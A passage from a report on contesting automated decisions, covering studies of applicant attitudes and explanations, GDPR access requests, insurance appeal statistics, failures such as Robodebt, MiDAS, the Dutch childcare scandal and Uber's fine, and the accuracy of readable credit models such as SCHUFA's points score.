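| Human re-review after a rejection | 15.6 |
| Option of a human evaluation from the start | 12.9 |
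| A "meaningful explanation" | 12.8 |
| Independent bias audit | 6.8 |

The value applicants placed on the re-review hardly changed with the error rate, and the confidence interval for the change lay entirely within 3 points of zero. If they had wanted the re-review only to correct mistakes, they should have valued it more when mistakes were common. Suppose it reverses half of all wrongful rejections. Among 100 qualified applicants, it would then reverse 5 rejections at the lowest error rate and 15 at the highest, so it should be worth three times as much at the highest rate. Since its average effect was 15.6 points, that would mean about 8 points at the lowest rate and 23 at the highest.

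Wang and colleagues think applicants may value procedure partly for its own sake, for example because it shows respect. They add that people might doubt whether an employer with an error-prone system would run a reliable appeal. Many participants may also have counted the attractive features on each side without thinking about how they would work together. The average payment and hourly rate imply that participants took about five minutes to answer the eight comparisons and several other questions.

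Applicants valued a human role that would not always have helped them. When AI screens first, no human sees the applications it rejects, so a wrongly rejected applicant is no better off than under AI alone. Participants still liked this arrangement almost as much as having a human make every decision, and their slight preference for human decisions did not grow with the error rate. The words "meaningful explanation" also added 12.8 points, although nobody told participants what the explanation would contain. An employer could therefore make its system considerably more acceptable without giving anyone a better chance of correcting a mistake.

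Participants chose between two hypothetical employers and could not reject both. Real applicants often have less choice. In the same study, 7.8% of participants doubted the legitimacy of AI hiring but still intended to apply to employers that use it, so an employer that receives many applications cannot conclude that applicants accept its methods.

### Whether people can spot an error

Many experiments with explanations cannot show whether people would notice a mistake in their files, because the participants have no existing files. In *Trust in Transparency* (2025), participants made ten simulated loan applications, entering an age, sex, income and loan amount each time. They received no explanation, a list of the most important inputs, a more detailed explanation or one they could question. The researchers encouraged them to consider whether the explanations were reasonable. But because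 participants had just entered the data themselves, they had no chance to discover an unexpected error, such as arrears belonging to someone with the same name.

Written scenarios have a similar limitation. One of the six in *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (2025) concerns Jane, a 67-year-old retiree whose bank refuses her a loan for home renovation, citing her credit score and financial history. She asks the bank's chatbot whether her age or retirement counted against her. Readers can judge whether its answer seems satisfying but cannot check it against Jane's finances, whereas a real applicant could, to some extent, check it against her own.

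People may also pay little attention to explanations. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, participants spent less than five seconds on the explanation in 44.8% of cases. In one explanation, the researchers hid an instruction to choose the incorrect option, and most participants did not follow it. Some may have read it and assumed it was a mistake. Participants were also taking advice on a low-stakes task, and someone who has just been denied a loan would probably read more carefully.

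None of these experiments tests Huang and Grote's view that people would find data errors more easily in a list of their inputs than through a counterfactual. A direct test would plant errors in some of the participants' own records and compare how many errors people find each way.

### What legal experts found missing

Lawyers who specialise in data protection should be better than most people at using an explanation to challenge a decision. For *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) contacted about 30 legal experts on the GDPR and automated decisions. Nine completed a questionnaire, and the researchers held six follow-up interviews of about half an hour each. Most participants were academics.

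In the questionnaire, they took the part of a bank's in-house legal adviser. The bank used a model of the same general type as the lender's 400 trees, and it was right 81.5% of the time. It had refused credit to two customers, one of whom it had correctly classed as high-risk and one whom it had misclassified. For both customers, every expert saw basic facts about the model and its accuracy, a chart of the inputs that mattered most across all customers (global SHAP), and two of three explanations of the individual decision:

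- a chart showing how each input had moved this customer's score (local SHAP);
- two altered versions of the customer who would have got credit, produced by a counterfactual method called DiCE;
- one rule that covered the refusal and another that would have led to approval, produced by a method called LORE.

| Explanation | Experts who saw it | Could a customer use it to contest the decision? | Could she use it to check that the decision was lawful and fair? |
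|---|---|---|---|
| Global SHAP | 9 | No | No |
| Local SHAP | 8 | Evenly divided | Mostly no |
| DiCE | 6 | Yes, by a small majority | Mostly no |
| LORE | 4 | Half no, half unsure | Divided |

The experts found the charts difficult, and some called them misleading. Several asked for plain text alongside or instead of the charts. The experts also wanted to know which data the model had learned from and how much each fact about the customer had affected the decision. With LORE's rules, they could not tell how a change in some other circumstance would affect the threshold for approval. Those interviewed about the type of explanation favoured a general account of the model followed by an account of the individual decision.

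Better presentation would not answer every objection. Experts in two interviews argued that the bank should also justify its decision. One pointed out that most of these explanations lack the kind of argument a customer would want to make.

The experts' opinions of DiCE depended on what they wanted it for. One thought it would help a customer check that the bank had entered her data correctly. Another described it as "great to make a customer happy", because it showed her how to improve her chances, but did not think it helped in assessing discrimination. This difference between recourse and contestation may explain why a small majority thought DiCE useful for a challenge while most doubted that it could show whether the decision was lawful.

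The experts gave similar assessments for the wrongly refused customer and the correctly refused one. This fits the formal results, because each of these methods describes how the model behaves, whether or not the model is right about the customer. It does not show that lawyers cannot recognise a wrong refusal, since the questions were about the quality of the explanations.

The study had so few participants that the exact splits mean little. State and colleagues acknowledge that some questions were leading, and they told participants to assume that the bank's explanations were truthful. This may be why nobody who completed the questionnaire saw a conflict of interest between the bank and the customer, although some experts did in the interviews.

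### Asking companies how they decide

*Beyond Explanation* (2026) distinguishes among people who get no reason, people who get a reason they cannot check, and people who have evidence but nowhere to submit it. A request under the GDPR's right of access can help the first two groups if the company answers properly.

Companies gave poor answers to early requests for explanations. For *An Empirical Investigation of the Right to Explanation Under GDPR in Insurance*, Dexe, Ledendal and Franke (2020) had customers ask seven insurers how they set premiums. The seven covered 90–95% of the Swedish home insurance market, and none gave a complete answer. Because it was unclear how much detail the GDPR required, the researchers could identify only one probable breach of the law, which was an answer that came too late. Sørum and Presthus approached 15 consumer companies at about the same time, and none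 explained its algorithms or automated decisions.

Customers later put the same question to 26 insurers in Denmark, Finland, the Netherlands, Poland and Sweden. Each insurer received only one request so that it would not realise researchers were involved. The replies were again incomplete, perhaps partly because the language versions of the GDPR differ. European insurers made little use of AI at the time, so the opacity of AI systems was probably not the main reason.

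In spring 2021, researchers watched 12 people in Germany ask their household insurers about automated decisions. None had used the right before, and several had trouble finding out where to send the request. All of these requests predate the CJEU's 2025 ruling on what an explanation must contain, so companies may now give better answers.

It is also difficult to tell whether a full answer is accurate. *Qualitative In-Depth Analysis of GDPR Data Subject Access Requests and Responses* (2025) compares the responses that seven large online services, including Amazon, Google and Facebook, sent in 2018 and 2023, and checks them against each company's privacy policy. This check can reveal that a company collects a kind of data it left out of its response. It cannot verify a company's account of how it makes decisions, because the company wrote both documents.

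Drivers for the ride-hailing platforms Uber and Ola got further by going to court. In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered the companies to explain several automated decisions, including Ola's scoring of drivers for likely fraud and Uber's closure of some drivers' accounts. The judges found that Uber's staff had played little more than a symbolic role in those closures, and they rejected trade secrecy as a reason to withhold the explanations. But the litigation had begun in 2020, and the drivers had the backing of a union and a data-rights organisation, which gave them much more leverage than someone who simply writes to a company.

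Regulators can investigate without waiting for individuals to sue. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, chose the right of access as the topic of a joint enforcement action in 2024. In January 2025, it reported that people still faced obstacles to using the right fully.

Another obstacle is that organisations may not realise they make automated decisions. The Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, spoke to 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. It concluded, according to the legal publisher Chambers, that many employers using automated recruitment were probably making solely automated decisions without recognising it. Thirty employers are too few to establish how common this is. But an employer that does not see its screening as automated is unlikely to tell applicants about their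 right to human intervention, and an applicant who gets a standard rejection email has little reason to ask for it.

On 11 November 2026, the European Data Protection Board chose automated decisions in recruitment as the topic of its 2027 joint action. The action will cover tools that screen candidates, the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions, and the related right of access. National authorities can choose whether to take part, so the extent of the checks may vary between countries.

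### Who appeals, and what reversal rates show

Figures on appeals are much more plentiful for American health insurance than for credit or hiring. Medicare is the American public health insurance programme for older people and some disabled people, and many of them get their cover through private plans known as Medicare Advantage. Nearly all members need the insurer's approval in advance for some treatments. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), an analysis by a health policy organisation, gives these figures for 2024:

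- The insurers refused 4.1 million requests in full or in part, or 7.7% of the total.
- Patients or their doctors appealed against 11.5% of the refusals.
- The insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of the refusals that came to appeal.

Some insurers use AI when they review requests, but the figures do not separate those decisions from decisions by staff alone. The figures therefore show how people use appeals in a large system, but not whether models make more mistakes than people.

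The third figure covers only the refusals that people appealed against. Those people are not a random sample, so the figure doesn't show that four in five of all refusals are wrong. Critics of one insurer's prediction model have treated a reversal rate as an error rate. At the rates above, people would appeal against 115 of every 1,000 refusals and win 93 of those appeals, and nobody would look again at the other 885. If we assume for now that every appeal reaches the right answer, both of the situations below would produce exactly those results.

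| | Most refusals correct | Most refusals wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals | 150 | 600 |
| Appeals against wrong refusals | 93 | 93 |
| Correct refusals | 850 | 400 |
| Appeals against correct refusals | 22 | 22 |
| Share of appeals that succeed | 81% | 81% |
| Wrong refusals that nobody corrects | 57 | 507 |

In the first situation, 62% of the people with a wrong refusal appeal. In the second, fewer than 16% do. If e is the share of refusals that are wrong, w the share of wrong refusals that people appeal against, and c the share of correct refusals that they appeal against, the reversal rate is

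R = e × w / [ e × w + (1 − e) × c ]

R equals e only if w and c are equal, which would mean that people without good grounds appeal just as often as people with them. That is unlikely, because an appeal takes effort and people with strong cases have more to gain from it. Without information about w and c, the error rate among the 1,000 refusals could be anywhere from 9.3%, if all 885 unchallenged refusals were correct, to 97.8%, if all 885 were wrong.

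Even the lower figure depends on the assumption that a reversal proves a mistake. KFF points out that some requests may have lacked the documents needed to justify the treatment. Suppose that 43 of the 93 successful appeals succeeded only because a doctor sent in a missing record. Then only 50 of those 93 refusals were unjustified, and the minimum error rate falls to 5%. The other 43 patients still had to wait for treatment they turned out to need, but better forms might prevent such refusals more easily than a better model would.

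Comparing reversal rates between insurers can mislead for the same reasons. Centene reversed 95.5% of appealed refusals, and Kaiser reversed 51.0%. Centene's initial decisions may have been worse, its members may have appealed only when they had a very strong case, or it may have refused more requests over missing paperwork. Kaiser's members appealed only 1.6% of refusals, so its reversal rate covers an especially small part of its decisions.

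A low appeal rate does not always come with a high reversal rate. In traditional Medicare, which the government runs directly, people appealed against 6.4% of refusals in 2022 and won only 28.7% of those appeals. For certain medical equipment, they appealed against 1.5% of refusals and won 63.9% of those appeals, while for non-emergency ambulance journeys they appealed against 19.6% and won 26.3%. This may be because only people with the strongest cases appeal over equipment, but the rules and the evidence also differ between the two services.

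An insurer or regulator can estimate the overall error rate by reviewing a random sample of the refusals that nobody challenged. If reviewers re-examined 200 of the 885 and found 20 wrong, they would estimate that about 10% of the unchallenged refusals, or 89, were wrong. Adding the 93 successful appeals gives 182 wrong refusals in 1,000, or about 18%, with a range of about 15% to 21% to allow for sampling error. The reviewers would also find patients who never appealed and could still get the treatment.

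## Records of deployed systems whose safeguards failed

An organisation that never re-examines its unchallenged decisions may learn of its mistakes only when outsiders investigate. Courts, auditors, parliaments and journalists have investigated several automated systems that harmed large numbers of people. Two of the best documented, Australia's Robodebt scheme and Michigan's unemployment-fraud system, used fixed rules, while the Dutch tax authority, the city of Rotterdam and an American health insurer used learned models. If safeguards failed mainly because of opacity, the learned models should have failed differently from the fixed rules.

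### Robodebt

Between July 2015 and November 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services used an automated system to recover benefits it thought it had overpaid. A person's benefit depended on income in each fortnight, but the tax office supplied an annual figure. According to LSJ's *Crude cruel and unlawful robodebt royal commission findings*, the software averaged the annual figure across fortnights and compared the result with what the person had declared.

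Suppose a student earns A$1,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then stops work and claims a benefit for the other 13. While on the benefit, she correctly declares no income. The software spreads her A$13,000 over 26 fortnights and assumes she earned A$500 in each. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$100, the software calculates that she owes A$200 for each fortnight on the benefit, or A$2,600 in total. In fact she owes nothing, and both the tax record and her declarations are accurate.

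Income averaging works only for people with steady earnings. In The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, an expert who reported to the royal commission on the scheme explains that many people on benefits had irregular earnings. Students were especially likely to be misjudged because the academic and tax years differ.

The department wrote to people about the mismatch and asked them to confirm or correct their income. In 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman criticised the early letters as unclear, partly because they left out the dedicated helpline's number. If someone did not reply, the department could use the averaged figure. The scheme covered benefits paid as far back as the 2010–11 financial year, as APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024) notes, so some people needed payslips that were several years old. A lawyer quoted in LSJ said this effectively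 made recipients prove they had no debt. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* adds that some could not respond because of disability, disadvantage or distress, and that the department applied its protections for vulnerable people inconsistently.

Staff had previously investigated about 20,000 mismatches a year. By late 2016, the department was sending about 20,000 letters a week, which left little chance for anyone to look at a case before the recipient complained.

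A federal judge, Bernard Murphy, found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, according to The Mandarin's *Robodebt failures 'should have been obvious' to senior public servants, judge finds*. The average claim was about A$4,100, and nearly nine in ten of these people paid at least some of what was claimed.

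Individual appeals exposed the fault years before the scheme ended. Community Legal Centres Australia say that many tribunal decisions rejected income averaging, but the department kept using it. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level and the department did not appeal against them, so one person's successful appeal did not help others. Test cases in the Federal Court led the government to concede in 2019 that it had no proper legal basis for debts calculated by averaging, and the court agreed, as the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement* records.

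A royal commission later called the scheme "neither fair nor legal", in a passage that Prime Minister Albanese quoted in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. The class action was reopened because of the commission's evidence. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), Justice Beach approved a new settlement and described the scheme as a "fiasco in public administration". The new claims included misfeasance in public office, which requires that officials knew they were acting unlawfully or were recklessly indifferent to whether they were. Because the parties settled, those claims did not go to a full trial. About 125,000 people are due compensation, according to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved*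 (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion.

### Michigan's automated fraud findings

In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced MiDAS, a system that went further than Robodebt's debt claims by making findings of fraud. It compared what claimants had reported with their employers' wage records and, if the two did not match, sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire. People who did not answer within ten days, or who chose certain answers, could automatically receive a finding of deliberate fraud. The software sometimes spread the wages an employer reported for a quarter evenly across its weeks, which can create false mismatches in the same way as Robodebt's averaging.

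The agency sent many questionnaires to online accounts that people had stopped checking because they no longer claimed benefits. The notices did not properly explain the evidence for fraud, so even people who read them had little evidence to rebut. A claimant had to repay the benefit plus a penalty of up to four times the amount, so a supposed overpayment of $1,000 could become a $5,000 debt before interest. The state could collect the debt from wages and tax refunds.

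The agency later reviewed its own findings, and *IEEE Spectrum* reported the results in 2018. Software alone had produced 40,195 fraud findings, and 85% of them were wrong. Staff had taken some part in another 22,589, and 44% of those were wrong. In total, about 44,000 findings were false. Involving staff was therefore not enough to prevent frequent errors. The error rate was lower in the cases they handled, but those cases may have differed from the rest, so the figures do not prove that staff involvement reduced errors.

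Claimants' appeals, their lawyers and a federal lawsuit in 2015 exposed the problem, and the agency stopped making fully automatic fraud findings that year. In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that people could seek damages from the state for violations of their right to due process. At that stage the court had to assume that the claimants' account was true, so it did not decide what had happened to each of them. The state then settled for $20 million.

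### The Dutch childcare benefits model

The Dutch tax authority pays childcare benefit in advance and checks later whether parents were entitled to it. From 2013, it used a learned model to give applications a risk score between 0 and 1, and staff examined the applications with the highest scores. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes the model, whose inputs included whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Staff did not learn why an application had scored highly, so they could not tell whether the score reflected a missing document or the applicant's nationality.

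The parents knew even less. Many had to supply more and more documents without finding out what the authority doubted, and some who asked for their files received pages that officials had almost entirely blacked out.

A written rule made a check so dangerous for parents. For years, the tax authority read the law as requiring parents to repay the whole benefit if they could not prove that they had paid their full share of the costs. Suppose childcare costs €11,000, the benefit covers €10,000 and the parent can prove that she paid €800 of the remaining €1,000. Under this all-or-nothing approach, she would owe the full €10,000 because of the missing €200. The country's highest administrative court accepted the approach until October 2019, so appealing did not help parents who had made small mistakes.

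The Dutch tax authority wrongly pursued tens of thousands of parents. Its model does not account for all of these cases, because investigators also targeted whole groups of parents who used the same childcare agency. The national ombudsman criticised one such investigation in 2017, and a parents' lawyer, two members of parliament and journalists then uncovered much of the rest. A parliamentary inquiry concluded in December 2020 that the authorities had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and the government resigned the following month. The Dutch data protection authority separately found that the tax authority had processed nationality data in an unlawful and discriminatory way, including in the model, and fined it €2.75 million in 2021.

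A readable model would have let officials see that nationality raised the score, and someone might have objected sooner. But it would not have changed how much a parent had to repay.

### Rotterdam's welfare-fraud scores

Between 2017 and 2021, Rotterdam used a machine-learning model to help choose which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate. The model had 500 decision trees and 315 inputs, including age, sex, language skills and caseworkers' subjective judgments. It is a real example of the kind of model that the lender with 400 trees uses.

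City staff called in people with high scores, questioned them, went through their finances and then decided whether they had broken a rule. The score did not by itself stop anyone's benefit. People under investigation did not learn how the model had scored them or why. An investigation can be frightening and intrusive even if it ends without a penalty, but nobody has established how many people the model wrongly selected.

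Rotterdam's Court of Audit warned in 2021 that the model could produce biased results, and the city stopped using it that year. Journalists at Lighthouse Reports and *WIRED* then obtained the model and its training data, and published their analysis as *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023). They ran the model on profiles that differed in chosen characteristics and found that being a woman, having children and speaking poor Dutch all tended to raise a person's score. Freiesleben and colleagues want decision subjects to be able to run what-if tests like these.

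These results show how the model behaved, but a higher score for a group is not necessarily a mistake. To check, the city would need to know how often people in each group broke the rules, but its data came largely from people officials had already chosen to investigate. The data also combined deliberate fraud with honest mistakes, so a group could look more fraudulent because its members made more errors filling in Dutch forms.

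It is also hard to say who should get an apology. Suppose the city investigates the 1,000 people with the highest scores, and a version of the model without the language inputs would have replaced 200 of them with others. The city investigated those 200 because of the language inputs, but some of them may have broken the rules. The city would also get a slightly different 200 if it retrained the model with new random settings. In Australia, officials could identify the affected debts much more easily by checking which ones relied on averaging.

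### The lawsuit over nH Predict

The evidence about UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer, is much less settled. Its subsidiary naviHealth used a tool called nH Predict to estimate how long older patients would need care after leaving hospital, for example in a nursing home. The tool compared each patient with records of earlier patients. In 2023 the health news site STAT reported that the company had pressed staff to end payment close to the date the tool predicted, and families of patients sued that November.

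The families allege that UnitedHealth used the predictions to override doctors and that patients could not see the reports about them. They say the tool was wrong 90% of the time, but that figure is the share of appealed denials that were reversed, not the tool's error rate. UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes coverage decisions. It says the predictions help staff and families plan care, and that medical directors apply Medicare's rules to decide what to cover.

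In February 2025, a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed several of the families' claims against UnitedHealth because federal Medicare law overrides them, but allowed the families to argue that the company broke its contracts, which said that clinical staff and doctors would make coverage decisions. The judge did not decide whether they had. A US Senate subcommittee reported in 2024 that the insurer's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022. This is consistent with the families' account but does not show that the nH Predict algorithm caused the rise.

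If the allegations are true, the main failure was how the company managed its reviewers. A doctor at the bedside can judge whether a patient is able to climb stairs without knowing how the tool produced its estimate of 17 days, but that judgment doesn't help the patient if the company expects its staff to follow the estimate.

### The Uber fine

On 21 August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority announced that it had fined Uber €824,990,000 over decisions that cut drivers off from their work between 2018 and 2022. The case may have had little to do with learned models, although news coverage presented it as being about algorithms managing workers.

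Uber's software monitored drivers' behaviour and customer ratings, and temporarily deactivated drivers' accounts when it detected signs of possible fraud. According to Sterling, in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, these signs included taking unnecessary detours that raised the fare and accepting trips without intending to complete them. Low customer ratings could also lead to temporary deactivation, and persistently low ratings to permanent deactivation. Drivers could not earn through Uber while their accounts were deactivated.

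The Dutch authority concluded that these were solely automated decisions, which the GDPR generally prohibits when they affect someone this seriously. *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by CNIL, the French regulator that worked on the case, refers to a "complete absence of human intervention". The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* lists a second violation, Uber's failure to tell drivers enough about the automated decisions, and says that Uber has since stopped both.

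Uber has appealed the decision, and no court has yet ruled on the fine. The company told Sterling that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, that it did not make them permanent without a human review, and that it had never automated permanent deactivations. In ABC News' *Uber fined nearly $1B by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions of accounts* (2026), it said that it had discontinued the policies years ago.

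These statements contradict the regulator about permanent deactivations for low ratings. They do not clearly deny that software alone imposed the temporary suspensions. The appeal over those suspensions may depend on whether losing a few days' income is serious enough for the GDPR's prohibition to apply. The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions* reported that neither side had published the full decision, which makes the evidence hard for others to assess.

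An earlier case gives some reason to want proof of human review. In the 2023 Amsterdam appeal over drivers' accounts, a risk team in Kraków had investigated each suspected fraud, but the judges found these human checks little more than symbolic, as WageIndicator's *April 2023* (2023) explains. Nobody from Uber had spoken to the drivers. Three of the four had received messages that did not specify what they had done wrong, according to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*. In October 2023, the court imposed €584,000 in penalty payments on Uber for not complying with its order to provide information, as Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) records. The case concerned only a few drivers, so it cannot establish what happened to others.

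Uber also calls the fine disproportionate, arguing that few people were affected. It says that in 2021, 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts because of low ratings. That figure excludes suspensions for suspected fraud, which had prompted the French drivers' complaint, and the regulator has not published a total. If Uber's figure is correct and 2021 was typical, about 630 drivers would have lost their accounts over low ratings in five years. The number of temporary suspensions cannot be estimated from this figure.

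The size of the fine depends on Uber's turnover and the harm. The legal maximum is 4% of worldwide annual turnover, which was about €44.5 billion in 2025. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) puts the fine at about 1.85% of turnover, a little under half the maximum. According to the article, companies have overturned or are challenging nearly 40% of the total value of GDPR fines, so Uber may end up paying less.

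The public accounts don't show that an opaque model caused the problem. PPC Land describes the software as acting on "threshold breaches", though that is the article's wording, not the regulator's. Ducato (2020) had already noted that many platforms can suspend or deactivate an account when its rating falls below a set level, which is a rule-based decision. If the cut-off were 4.60 and a driver's average were 4.57, Uber could explain the deactivation in one sentence, and the driver could reply that passengers had marked her down for delays caused by roadworks. Someone would have to read her reply, but that person wouldn't need to be an expert in machine learning.

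The published summaries do not specify whether Uber detected fraud with a simple rule, such as flagging any trip 30% longer than the recommended route, or with a learned model, which might combine dozens of signals. The legal finding would be the same either way, because the GDPR's prohibition depends on the effect of the decision and the absence of human involvement.

### Which failures came from complexity

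The table separates causes that inquiries, audits, reporting or the agencies' own reviews have documented from those that are still in dispute.

| Cause | Documented | Alleged or under appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable data or a wrong calculation | Robodebt, MiDAS, Dutch benefits, Rotterdam | nH Predict |
| People had to disprove the accusation | Robodebt, MiDAS, Dutch benefits | |
| No effective human check | Robodebt, MiDAS, Dutch benefits | nH Predict, Uber |
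| Missing or inadequate reasons | Robodebt, MiDAS, Dutch benefits, Rotterdam | nH Predict, Uber |
| Complexity of a learned model | Possible contributor in Dutch benefits and Rotterdam | nH Predict |

Robodebt and MiDAS harmed the largest known numbers of people, and neither used an opaque model. Their calculations were simple enough to do by hand. The harm occurred because officials treated a mismatch in the data as proof, did not have staff check the result first, and left people to disprove it. The same weaknesses appeared in the Dutch benefits scandal, where a learned model chose many of the cases. Secrecy and poor validation also mattered more than complexity in the Houston and Idaho lawsuits, and secrecy was the main complaint in the Loomis case.

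Secrecy and complexity are easy to confuse because both leave a person without reasons for a decision. In the Dutch case, the tax authority could have told officials and parents that nationality was an input, however complicated the model was. Rotterdam could have published its list of 315 inputs. Complexity explains only why nobody could have summarised how those inputs combined to produce one person's score.

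Complexity clearly affected how people found and repaired the faults. Once Australians understood income averaging, anyone with irregular earnings could see why it was wrong, and a single legal concession undermined every debt that relied on it. Rotterdam's critics needed access to the model, technical skills and many test runs, and their evidence was about groups. That evidence was enough to criticise the model, but a person contesting her own investigation would still have had to show that it was unjustified.

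These cases may understate the danger of learned models, because the Dutch and Rotterdam models only selected people for staff to check, while MiDAS and Robodebt produced accusations and debts directly. An agency that let an opaque model decide who had committed fraud would combine MiDAS's lack of human checks with Rotterdam's lack of clear reasons, and these cases don't show how many people that would harm.

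### Why known failures are a biased sample

These cases are public because somebody managed to expose them. They cannot show how often automated systems fail, because systems that work do not prompt public inquiries. They are also a poor guide to whether rules or learned models fail more often.

Suppose 100 rule-based systems and 100 learned models fail equally badly. Faulty rules are easier to recognise, so outsiders expose 30 of the rule-based systems but only 5 of the learned models. Anyone counting scandals would conclude that rule-based systems fail six times as often as learned models. The bias could also run the other way, because journalists and regulators are now particularly interested in AI and may look harder at learned models.

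A similar bias affects the causes in the table. If a benefits office makes a bad calculation, competent staff who listen to complaints will probably correct it before it affects thousands of people. Only offices without such staff are likely to face a parliamentary inquiry. Ineffective review will therefore appear in nearly every famous case, even if most offices review decisions well. The pattern fits the idea that good review prevents large failures, but testing that idea would require studying comparable offices whose errors never became scandals.

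The people affected also need a way to find out that others have the same problem. Australians who received debt letters could compare them. The Uber investigation began after 171 French drivers went to a human rights organisation, and a digital rights group helped drivers request data about the decisions. But a survey that the Dutch authority published in April 2026 found that nearly two in five residents did not know they had a right to human intervention in automated decisions, according to PPC Land.

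Public bodies are probably also overrepresented among the known cases, because auditors can inspect them, parliaments can question the responsible ministers, and journalists can use freedom-of-information laws. Private lenders and employers face less of this scrutiny. A job applicant whom a model wrongly ranks 300th out of 400 may receive only a standard rejection email, with no sign that she and 50 other applicants were rejected because of the same error.

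## Readable models, fuller records and stronger review: the evidence for each remedy

Robodebt, MiDAS and the Dutch benefits scandal left people without usable reasons, evidence they could check or a reviewer willing to act. To fill these gaps, reformers have proposed that organisations use readable models, let the people affected test the evidence, and give reviewers the means to reverse decisions and get faulty systems corrected. Only parts of these proposals are in use so far.

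### How accurate readable models are

In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin urged organisations to use readable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining opaque ones afterwards. An explanation that matched an opaque model perfectly would be a copy of it, so any simpler explanation must be wrong about some people. Rudin also disputed the common belief that readable models predict less accurately. When the data are tables of meaningful facts such as income and debts, many models often perform about equally well, and Rudin expected at least one of them to be readable.

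Recent comparisons support this for some readable models. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) compares six methods on 24 real datasets using AUC, which for loans would be the chance that a model scores a random person who repays above a random person who defaults. LightGBM, which builds large collections of decision trees, averaged 0.9094. The explainable boosting machine (EBM), which adds up a separate curve for each input and sometimes for pairs of inputs, averaged 0.9080. The paper's own, more compact models trailed the leading methods by 0.006 to 0.014.

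To see what these gaps could mean for applicants, suppose that a lender sets its threshold to refuse 80% of the people who would default, and that the scores of repayers and defaulters follow bell curves of equal width.

| Model | AUC | Wrongful refusals among 10,000 people who would repay |
|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | 0.9094 | 1,470 |
| EBM | 0.9080 | 1,498 |
| Compact model, 1.4 points below LightGBM | 0.8954 | 1,751 |

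The EBM wrongly refuses 28 more people than LightGBM, and the compact model 281 more. Readable reasons could make up for this if they helped more people get wrongful refusals reversed. If reviews reverse 5% of LightGBM's wrongful refusals, they would have to reverse just over 20% of the compact model's to leave the same number of people wrongly refused. That would be hard to achieve, because many of these people have accurate files that resemble those of people who default. The case for readability is therefore much stronger with the EBM, although someone checking its score by hand may have to look up dozens of curves.

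A newer kind of opaque model, the pretrained tabular model, has made Rudin's claim about accuracy harder to defend. Developers train it on a huge number of tables, many of them artificial. A lender gives it a table of past loans and a new applicant's data, and it estimates her chance of default without further training. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) compared 33 methods on 14 datasets of loan defaults. Two pretrained models, TabPFN-3 and TabICLv2, had the best average results. TabPFN-3 had a higher AUC than logistic regression, the traditional readable method in credit scoring, on all 14 datasets.

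The advantage was largest when there were few past loans or very few defaults, so a big consumer lender may gain less than a small one. *TabTune* (2025), which presents software for using pretrained models, puts their usual advantage over collections of decision trees at two to four percentage points of accuracy, or 20 to 40 more correct decisions in every 1,000. The paper also suggests that trees may still be preferable for large, well-labelled datasets.

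These models are harder to explain than the lender's 400 trees, because each prediction depends on the whole table of past loans. *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026) found some orderly structure in one model's internal values, but this is far from explaining why one applicant was refused. Pretraining might also help readable models. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) describes an earlier system, GAMformer, that uses a pretrained model to produce a separate curve for each input.

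A lender deciding whether a readable model is accurate enough has to try several readable methods on its own loans, not just the one with the best reputation. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) tested sixteen such methods on 216 datasets and found no stable ranking for classification tasks, such as yes-or-no predictions. If the lender says it needs an opaque model for accuracy, a regulator can reasonably ask to see how the readable methods performed on its loans.

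### Germany's points-based credit score

SCHUFA, the credit agency in the CJEU's 2023 case, now offers a readable score to companies across Germany. Huertas reports in *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms* that SCHUFA launched the score on 17 March 2026 and cut its inputs from about 250 data attributes to 12 criteria. Each criterion earns points, which add up to a score between 100 and 999. SCHUFA says that consumers and companies now see the same score for the first time.

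Jäger (2026), in *Neuerungen bei der Schufa*, lists the points for all twelve criteria. These six carry the most weight:

| Criterion | Points | What earns the most points |
|---|---|---|
| Payment problems | 100–264 | None on record |
| Enquiries and new contracts for current accounts and credit cards in the past year | 0–117 | Staying with the same bank |
| Enquiries from outside banking in the past year | 0–99 | No more than one |
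| Time at current address | 0–94 | 20 years or more |
| Age of oldest credit card | 0–81 | 15 years or more |
| Age of oldest bank contract | 0–69 | A long-standing contract |
| The other six criteria together | 0–275 | |

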